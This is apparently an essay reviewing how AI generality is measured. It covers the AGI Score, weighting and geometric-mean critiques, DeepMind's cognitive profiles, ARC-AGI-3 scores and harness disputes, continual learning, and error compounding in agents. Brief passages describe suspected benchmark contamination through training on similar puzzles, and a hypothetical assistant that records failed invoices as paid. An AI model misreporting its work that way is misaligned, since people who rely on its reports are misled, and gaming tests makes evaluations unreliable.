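GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked altogether in this assessment, and another thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 did not improve on speed, retrieval or long-term memory storage. Speed stayed at three points because GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates quickly but is slow with images and sound. Retrieval stayed at four because both models often made things up. Neither model could store anything new for the long term, so neither could recall a film that a user had discussed with it the previous weekend.

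GPT-5's scores are the best-known example of a jagged profile, meaning very strong performance on some abilities and weak performance on others that people find easy. It had full marks in calculus and none for remembering a grocery list from the day before. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so in a person this profile would probably suggest a neurological problem. But how jagged a profile looks depends on the test. On a test scaled to what language models find easy, people would look just as uneven, because they can remember last weekend but can't read a long novel in a minute.

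Unlike most benchmarks, the score allows a system at most ten points under each heading. GPT-5 already had all ten for mathematics in 2025, so the proofs of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, would not raise the total, which is reasonable for a measure of breadth.

The score's weak point is its comparison with people, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not report how a sample of well-educated adults scores on the same tasks. They explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than having a college degree, and a 5 on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student in about the top fifth of those who take it. Many graduates would struggle to get a 5 in two sciences without preparation. So 57% is a share of a list of tasks, and nobody knows how far below a typical educated adult's score it is.

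The scores are also old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the website for *A Definition of AGI* still covered only the same two models. No newer model seems to have a published score calculated the same way. In September, the AGI Society reviewed the evidence on Astra and found that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a composite index that covers newer models. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The index suggests that progress continued after GPT-5, but its tests and scale differ from those of the AGI Score, so the 162 cannot be converted into an AGI Score.

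Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, assessed how hard it would be to gain each of the points GPT-5 had missed. They expected ordinary engineering to gain nearly all of them. On a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Only memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, perhaps one as large as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028.

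### Whether equal weights are fair

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability a 10% weight to reward breadth, and they admit that other weights could be reasonable. Oddly, planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a beat, so a system that could not plan at all could still score 99%.

The score also depends on how the abilities are divided and counted. The list of 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately, which doubles the weight of long-term memory. If the two were combined and the resulting nine abilities weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 61%. Leaving out speed instead, which the DeepMind team does not treat as a cognitive faculty, would give it 60%, while counting memory storage twice would give it 52%.

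*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a more drastic alternative, a measure of generality that draws on the same theory but covers only five domains. One domain, sensing and movement, counts for half of the total score, on the grounds that the body is central to human thinking. A system with full marks in the other four domains and none in that one would score 50%.

Aguilera Briones points out that CHC theory specifies which abilities to test, but not how to weight them, adapt human tests to machines, or combine the results. Using an outside theory makes it harder for a company to choose abilities its own product does well on, but it doesn't help decide whether hearing matters as much as reasoning.

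Equal weights are a defensible default when nobody knows the right ones. Improving on them would mean choosing the weights that best predict some outcome, such as how well a system performs in various jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation, so they have no outcome against which to check the weights.

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 under all ten headings, so it would not rank below GPT-4 under any set of weights. The evidence that the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that 43% of it was left, which depends on the weights.

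### Averages that hide a zero

In an average, high scores on some abilities can offset a zero on another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to fix the total instead. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest limits the rest. In place of the ordinary average he uses a family of averages called the generalised mean:

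AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here s_i is the score on ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

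If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, its ordinary average is 50%, its geometric mean is 30% and its harmonic mean is 18%. For a system that scores 50% on both, all three are 50%.

Since it isn't obvious which p is right, Fourati calculates AGI_p for every value from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve, which is half the area under it. He applied this to the first version of the scores:

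| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make the product of its scores zero. The 16% is above zero only because Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001, which he interprets as the least competence a test could detect.

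The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Written as fractions of 1, GPT-5's nine other scores in the first version multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072

Multiplying by the floor of 0.000001 gives 0.000000009072, whose tenth root is 0.157, or 15.7%, which agrees with Fourati's figure. With a floor of 1%, the product is 0.00009072 and its tenth root is 0.394, so GPT-5 scores 39%.

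The geometric mean of a profile containing a zero depends mostly on the floor. GPT-5's scores are the same in both calculations, but every tenfold cut in the floor lowers the result by about a fifth. There is no natural place to stop cutting, and nobody has measured a model's memory to one part in a million. The result also depends on the scale. Fourati's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and applying the same floor on that scale, where it is a hundred times smaller relative to full marks, gives 9.9%.

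The area measure is less sensitive to the choice of floor, but still too sensitive. It gives GPT-5 24% with Fourati's floor, about 22% with no floor, and about 36% with a floor of 1%. With no floor, a single zero makes the generalized mean zero across the half of the range from p = −1 to p = 0, however good the other nine scores are. A system with full marks for nine abilities and a zero for the tenth would then average 90% but have an area of less than 40%.

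These measures are also extremely sensitive to small improvements near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, to 61%, while its geometric mean would jump from 16% to 55%. A real improvement in memory might well deserve such a jump, but much of the jump would come from the first 1%, which is too little memory to be of much use.

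Fourati supports the area measure by noting that its results are close to scores on difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 24% on the area measure and between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4 scores 7% on the area measure and about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, the percentages are in different units, and GPT-5's scores would no longer be close with a floor of 1%. Fourati also applied his method to 17 benchmarks for newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those benchmarks do not correspond to the ten abilities, so the results don't update the AGI Score.

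Fourati is right that an average can conceal a missing ability, and his curve shows how quickly the total falls when strong abilities can no longer compensate for weak ones. The curve is less useful as a measure of distance from AGI. If every ability is essential, it would be simpler to set a minimum for each one and check whether the system reaches it. Human performance is the obvious basis for choosing sensible minimums.

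### DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind make that comparison with people the centre of their method. They start with ten faculties of their own. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech, text and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

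The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

Their procedure has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and including some that people find easy. The tasks should be kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile, with the uncertainty in each.

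Comparing a system with adults on each ability, without combining the results into a total, fixes two faults in the AGI Score. "Better than 70% of adults" means the same thing for attention as for memory, while seven points out of ten does not. Without a total, there are also no weights to argue about, and a high score in one ability can't offset a zero in another.

Someone still has to decide which profile counts as general. Burnell and colleagues think a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. That standard is demanding. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but most of the sample would probably still fall short on at least one. A system could therefore miss the standard and still have a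 profile much like an ordinary adult's.

The two teams would also treat memory aids differently. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model rereads an enormous transcript because it can't store memories, or looks up facts that it can't reliably recall. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and consider only what it achieves. If an assistant writes notes to a file every evening and reads them back in the morning, the file is part of its memory under DeepMind's rules, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say it hides the lack of one. Researchers running controlled tests of learning that lasts between sessions have to decide beforehand whether such aids count as memory.

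The paper doesn't profile any real system. Burnell and colleagues drew profiles of three imaginary systems to show what results might look like. They judged that existing benchmarks were not good enough to produce real profiles, partly because many of the better ones are public. In March 2026 their employer opened a contest, with $200,000 in prizes, to design tests for the five faculties with the largest evaluation gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The framework can't show whether Astra or any other system is general until someone applies it to that system and to a real sample of adults.

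### Human categories and machines

CHC theory is based on differences between people, which makes it a strange foundation for a test of machines. Factor analysis can find an ability only if people vary in it, so the theory can leave out abilities that everyone shares. For example, practically every adult knows that a colleague who leaves the room and comes back is the same person. Intelligence tests for adults don't include this, and it wouldn't show up as a factor if they did, but a machine might get it wrong.

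This problem affects DeepMind's list less, because Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that all healthy people have. But it is still a list of human faculties, and Burnell and colleagues accept that some of these may not matter for machines and that machines may have cognitive processes that people lack.

These definitions require a system to match people, so the abilities tested have to be human ones. This is a good reply to the objection that human categories don't suit machines, but it doesn't justify assuming that a test which measures an ability in people measures the same ability in a machine.

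As with the bar exam, long experience connects a person's result on a short memory test with other abilities, but for a language model that connection has to be established separately. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes using a score to describe how a system did on certain tasks from using it to predict how it will do on others, which requires evidence from those other tasks. It cites a case in which language models' ranking on human psychometric tests did not match their ranking by behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These are attitudes, not abilities, so the case doesn't show that the AGI Score fails in the same way, but it is a reason to check.

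Researchers can also run factor analysis on AI models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute treated 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025 as test-takers and benchmarks as their tests. Among the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks, a single component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%, so language models appear at first to have more general intelligence, in the psychologists' sense, than people do.

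Much of that 90% is probably due to time, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which makes all the scores rise together even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated. Krakauer therefore also looked within shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The share peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when a second dimension seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall. The 64% figure comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that it can't be confirmed statistically. His benchmarks also cover mostly knowledge, mathematics and programming, and none of them tests hearing or lasting memory. If the finding holds up, one change in how companies train models altered how the models' abilities relate to one another within about a year. A fixed list of human abilities would then still be a reasonable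 list of what to test, but a poor guide to which machine abilities go together.

GPT-5's results show signs of this. Two of the three points it lost for reasoning were on induction, and Khoja and Hiscott looked into why. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test that involves finding the missing piece of a pattern, models did worse than most people. When testers described the same problems in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. Enlarging the grid of a logic puzzle without changing its logic also caused a large drop in performance. The models could apparently do much of the reasoning but had trouble seeing the problem.

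Poor vision therefore lowered GPT-5's scores for reasoning and speed as well as visual processing, and it accounted for the loss of three of the four points for visual working memory. Although these are scored as four separate human abilities, the shortfalls may largely reflect a single weakness in the model, and fixing it could raise all four scores.

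## Experiments on learning in unfamiliar settings

Adaptation accounts for only one of the hundred points in the AGI Score, but it is nearly all of intelligence as Chollet defines it. Testing it requires truly new tasks, because a system can't succeed on those by memorisation. A general system also has to handle new tasks all the time, since nobody can train it in advance for every unusual request from future customers.

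Chollet published his first test of this kind, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Those models later did well on ARC-AGI-1 and on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, but perhaps not by reasoning alone. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, points out in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a company can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train it on the solutions, until the test's puzzles are hardly new to it. The foundation thinks something like this happened, intentionally or not. While working on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)". The puzzles do encode green as 3, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's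 name.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by replacing the puzzles with games, which it released on 25 March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no rules or stated goal and has to work out what counts as winning. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and that whatever it writes in its reply will carry over to the next turn.

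The first level of each game is easy and shows how the controls work. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so a key does not look like a key. They relied only on knowledge that practically everyone has, such as that objects persist and bump into one another. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

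The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private, half for testing companies' models and half for an annual contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public set should not help much.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A total of 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game could qualify if at least two of its ten players finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

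### How the scoring works

For each level, the testers divide the number of actions in a human baseline, h, by the number that the AI took, a, and square the result:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is the square of that, 0.01 or 1%. Without the squaring, the score would be 10%, which the foundation considers too generous to a system that finishes the level by blind trial and error. But testers end an official run at five times the baseline, in this case 50 actions, so an AI that needed 100 would score zero, and the lowest possible score for finishing a level is 4%.

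The 1.15 caps the reward for beating the baseline, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. The paper gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring and so allows 132%. This matters little, because the score for a whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the player finished, which is at most 100%. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

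To set the baseline for each level, the testers rank only the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. They use the upper median, which is third place when four or five people finished. The rule was stricter at launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was then the second-best of the ten players, and beating it earned nothing extra.

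Even the newer baseline is a fairly high standard, since it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level but took 40% more actions than the baseline would score about 51%, so an average of 48% does not mean that testers failed half the games.

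### From under 1% to 100%

No model reached 1% at launch. The highest score in the April paper was 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With five-level games, a model could earn that score by finishing the first level at the human pace in about one game out of thirteen and failing every other level.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually noticed what a key did but failed to turn the observation into a rule they could plan with. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for this to work. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model stuck to its theory and never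 recovered. Because a model can solve a level without learning the game, a single success on a new task is weak evidence of understanding.

Scores rose quickly from July. The standard harness, ARC Prize's own software for running the games, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Some of the higher scores in the table come from a harness called the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

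| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The best listed scores are now so close together that the benchmark is saturated. The standard-harness scores still distinguish the models, with Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, the reverse of their order in the last column.

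Cheaper models have not kept up. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 had shown the same pattern in July, with 92.5% and 7.8%. Evidently, a model that can work out a rule from examples on a page cannot always find one by trying things out, although both could be listed as the same human ability, "reasoning about unfamiliar problems."

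Astra doesn't appear to have succeeded by trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model invented a compact notation for each game, in which a single line might record the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. At maximum reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would need to explore much more. Instead, it found that performance was closer to all or nothing, and that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it understands how a game works.

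The comparison slightly favors Astra. The human testers earned $5 for solving a game however many moves they took, so they had no financial reason to save moves by thinking longer. The score also ignores computation. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted. Chollet's definition, however, is based on how much experience a learner needs, and by that measure Astra did better than the typical person who finished.

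### The dispute over harnesses

Much of the argument about these scores is about memory. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that Sol scored only 7.8%, since it had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's engineers looked at the recordings and blamed two features of the standard harness.

Sol reasons in private text before it makes a move. The harness deleted that text after every action, so on the next turn Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, and it had to work out the game again. The harness also cut the start of the history once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is about forty screens of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. In a long game, Sol therefore lost the early experiments that had shown it what the keys did.

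OpenAI then reran the public games with two settings already used in its products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support it. The 7.8% came from the private games, so it is not comparable with the 38.3%.

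Chollet accepted part of the criticism. In his reply, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes, he ruled out harnesses that somebody had built for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. General settings that any customer could switch on were acceptable, he said, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways:

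| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the results. In the bottom row, the model does no private reasoning, so there is none to preserve, and most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% presumably came from compaction. Oddly, in the standard harness, the model does better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

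OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, and many reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and notes that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. Comparing runs of the same kind still shows a large improvement. On the like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an eightfold rise in two months. In the runs that kept the reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% on the harder set of games, and Sol scored 38.3%.

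Whether the harness belongs to the system depends on what it contributes. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. A harness like that contains people's ideas about how to play, and those people should get most of the credit for the 97.1%. Retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no ideas about games, let the model remember why it made its last move, roughly as every human tester could.

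That makes 99.9% the fairer figure to compare with people, and it fits Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to test the whole system. ARC Prize still publishes the standard score because the test conditions are the same for every company's model, and because ARC Prize believes an AGI should be able to solve the games even under those conditions. The standard score is useful, but the conditions are harsh. Few people would do well at an unfamiliar game if they lost their train of thought after every move and could keep only what they had written down. The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra takes notes as well as how well it learns.

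### Reasons for doubt about a perfect score

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that each game has a definite goal that a designer set for the player to find. A new job usually has none of these features. An employee who works out what one customer wants cannot count on the next one wanting it too, and may never find out whether she succeeded. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

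The games may also be less unfamiliar than they once were. Companies have known the format since March at the latest, and they could have trained models on similar games without seeing any of the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence for this from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5's lead over its predecessor was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, though his test cannot reveal what data Anthropic used. The evidence concerns a model that scored 30.2%, and running Astra and Fable 5.2 on the same puzzles would help show whether the suspicion applies to them.

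The annual contest gives a further reason for caution. Its entrants build systems specifically for the benchmark, and the winning solutions can run offline. At a preview in August 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. In December 2026, Faisal reports, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, puts it 1.40 points behind. Both entries scored higher than Astra did in the standard harness, though on a different set of private games, and nobody would call them AGI. A specialised system can therefore earn most of the available points on ARC-AGI-3. The result is more impressive from a general-purpose model, because the same model also writes software and proves theorems, but the evidence of generality then comes from that combination of abilities rather than from the games.

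The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with a focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The foundation has always described its series as a measure of whatever gap remains, and it said in advance what a perfect score on the third version would not prove, though sceptics may think it is changing the standard again.

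### Learning that lasts

When Astra finishes a game, the model itself is unchanged. ARC Prize describes carrying a lesson from one level to the next as continual learning, but researchers usually use the term for a system that keeps acquiring skills for as long as it is in use and retains the old ones. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage reflected a similar lack of lasting learning.

Suppose an assistant doing a firm's accounts discovers on Monday that one supplier writes dates in the American order. It will get that supplier's invoices right as long as the discovery is in its context, the text a model reads before each reply. When the conversation ends, the assistant loses the discovery unless it has written a note to a file. With the note, it can get the dates right on Tuesday too, if it opens the file and understands what it wrote. The other option is to change the model's weights,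 the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The assistant would then need no reminder, and it might also become quicker to suspect ambiguous dates from other suppliers.

The essay *Continual Learning*, a response to *A Definition of AGI*, distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. A household robot that can look up which plants it watered last week has a memory, but it would have to get better at looking after plants to count as a continual learner. The essay treats stored notes and retrieved documents as workarounds, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

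That was a reasonable description in 2025, but the experiments with harnesses make the division look less sharp. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A program like this is a note that contains a skill, and an assistant that saves it can use the skill next month with no change to its weights. However, Astra's programs were specific to each game, whereas a good human player would also get a little better at games in general.

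Astra's two sets of scores also work as an experiment on memory, because the model and games were the same and only the information the software let the model keep was different. At maximum effort, the model scored 36 points lower when it relied on its own notes. Notes are useful only if they include what will matter later, and a player who doesn't yet understand a game often can't predict that. Alexis Fox, one of the researchers behind the Duke harness, and several co-authors took a different approach, which won first place for papers in this year's contest. Their software records all of the model's observations and actions, and the model searches this record with code as needed. The model doesn't have to decide in advance what to remember, but it still has to search for the right things.

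Changing the weights has a different problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A very small network is enough to show it. Let the output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose that the network has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights equal to 1. Now train it on one new example, in which x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the right answer is 3. Since x₂ is zero, changing w₂ makes no difference to the error, so training leaves it alone and raises w₁ to 3. The network gets the new example right. But if both inputs are 1 again, it now answers 4.

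With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the network would have answered both examples correctly, giving 3 for the new one and 2 for the old one. Training missed this solution because the new example contained no information about preserving the old answer. A language model has billions of weights, and most of them contribute to many abilities at once, so a few weeks of training on one firm's invoices could damage its French or its caution about medical advice without anyone thinking to check.

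The obvious remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This leads the small network to the solution that satisfies both, but a large model would have to repeat much of its earlier training each time it learned something new. Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones, or penalise changes to the weights that seem to matter most for old tasks. These two methods protect what the model has learned by limiting how much it can change, which also limits what else it can learn.

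*Continual Learning* concludes that any confident forecast of AGI is an illusion, because there has been no progress on lasting learning and so forecasters have no trend to extend. It is right about confidence, but the lack of progress so far should not reassure anyone that AGI is far off. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also close to zero in spring 2026, and less than six months after the benchmark's launch Astra scored 62.7% in the harder of its two harnesses.

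ARC-AGI-3 can measure little about lasting learning because its designers chose games with as little in common as possible. To test for it, experimenters could give a system one set of games and, a week later, the same games along with new ones that share some of their mechanics. A fresh copy of the system would play the second round as a control. If the experienced copy needed fewer actions than the fresh one on the old games, it would have remembered them. If it also needed fewer on the related games, it would have learned something more general. Deleting its notes and repeating the second round would show how much of the improvement depended on them. If the system had updated its weights, the experimenters would also need to test unrelated skills it had before the first session, to see whether the new learning had weakened them.

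## Measurements of accuracy and reliability

A system that can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person may still be unfit to do a firm's accounts, if it gets one invoice in fifty wrong and nobody can tell which. Complaints about the accuracy of AI usually run together four things that researchers can measure separately:

- average accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right
- consistency, whether it gets the same result when someone repeats the task
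- calibration, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time
- honest reporting, whether it tells the user when it has failed or skipped part of the job

Suppose two assistants each process 90 of 100 invoices correctly. One always fails on invoices from the same ten suppliers, so the firm can send those to a clerk and leave the rest unchecked. The other has a one in ten chance of failing on any invoice, so someone has to check all 100 unless the assistant is well calibrated and flags the invoices it is likely to have got wrong. If it records failed invoices as paid, the firm may not find out until the suppliers call.

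### How errors compound

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job, the chance of getting through n steps is

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the success rate rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. To complete 99% of these jobs, it must leave no more than about one error uncorrected in every 10,000 steps.

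Because errors compound across steps, a small improvement in each step can make a large difference to the whole job. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, offers this as the best explanation for a sudden change in late 2025, when programmers who had found coding agents useless in October were handing them whole projects by December. He could find no breakthrough behind the change. In his account, errors at each step had become rare enough that programmers could delegate a well-specified task more quickly than they could do it themselves.

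The formula assumes that errors are independent, but often they are clustered, and clustered errors ruin fewer jobs than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent errs on 10% of steps in the one job in ten that has confusing instructions, and never errs in the others, so that its overall error rate is 1% of steps. Nearly all the confusing jobs fail, but the rest succeed, so about 90% of jobs come out right without any error-catching.

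Clustering also makes errors harder to catch. An agent that misreads a currency at the third step will convert every later figure wrongly, and if it reviews its own work with the same misunderstanding, it will approve them all. A review that catches nine in ten careless slips may catch far fewer misreadings.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals in those fields to do the tasks as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed, though it uses estimates for some tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's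 success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve crosses those success rates.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent spends on it. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The curve is easiest to use in terms of odds:

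odds of success = (T/t)ᵏ

Here t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and a 95% chance is 19 to 1.

For Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both of METR's figures. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which is 10.7 times shorter. Since 10.7ᵏ has to equal 4, k is about 0.585, and the formula then gives a horizon for any other success rate:

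| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

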